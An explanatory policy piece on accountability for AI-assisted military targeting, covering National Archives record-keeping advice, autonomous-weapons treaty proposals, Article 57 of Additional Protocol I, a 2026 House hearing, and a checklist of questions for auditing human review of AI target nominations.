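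The National Archives says agencies should keep AI outputs they rely on in decisions, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. In October the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a briefing on whether such records exist for military operations. There is reason to ask, because when the Pentagon was pressed about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Besides the AI's output, an auditor needs a record of the reviewer's answer and of what the reviewer had to do to give it.

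The international debate is mostly about autonomous weapons. Hehir, a campaigner, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has urged states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and can't comply with the law of war. Neither proposal would cover a system in which a human approves each target in 20 seconds. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does cover such a system, because the duty to do "everything feasible to verify" a target applies to the quality of the check, but the article doesn't mention records.

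On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio reported that Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate human control. This is an argument rather than a finding about any particular system, but it is hard to dispute, because a button with no practical way to refuse would produce the same log as a careful review. Under the EU supervisor's more demanding definition, oversight is effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". That definition would suit targeting well, although it comes from guidance on automated decisions in general and binds no army.

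### Questions to ask about a procedure

- What happens to a nomination that nobody answers? Outside self-defence, it should stay off the target list, and the log should show it as unanswered.
- How many minutes and fields does each answer take on an ordinary day? Time both, including any phone calls that follow a rejection.
- May a reviewer reject a target because the evidence is too weak, without showing that the person or place is civilian?
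- Does anyone check the target against a source that the software did not use?
- Does the reviewer record an estimate before seeing the score?
- If every invalid nomination had to be rejected, would the reviewers have time to do it?
- Can a rejected target come back without new evidence on the point that sank it?
- Does a commander who overrules a rejection have to write down why, and does the strike crew see the original objection?
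- Who can declare a target urgent, and what share of strikes goes that way?
- Has the force run seeded cases under normal workload, and will it show an outsider both the bad targets its reviewers caught and the good ones they turned down?
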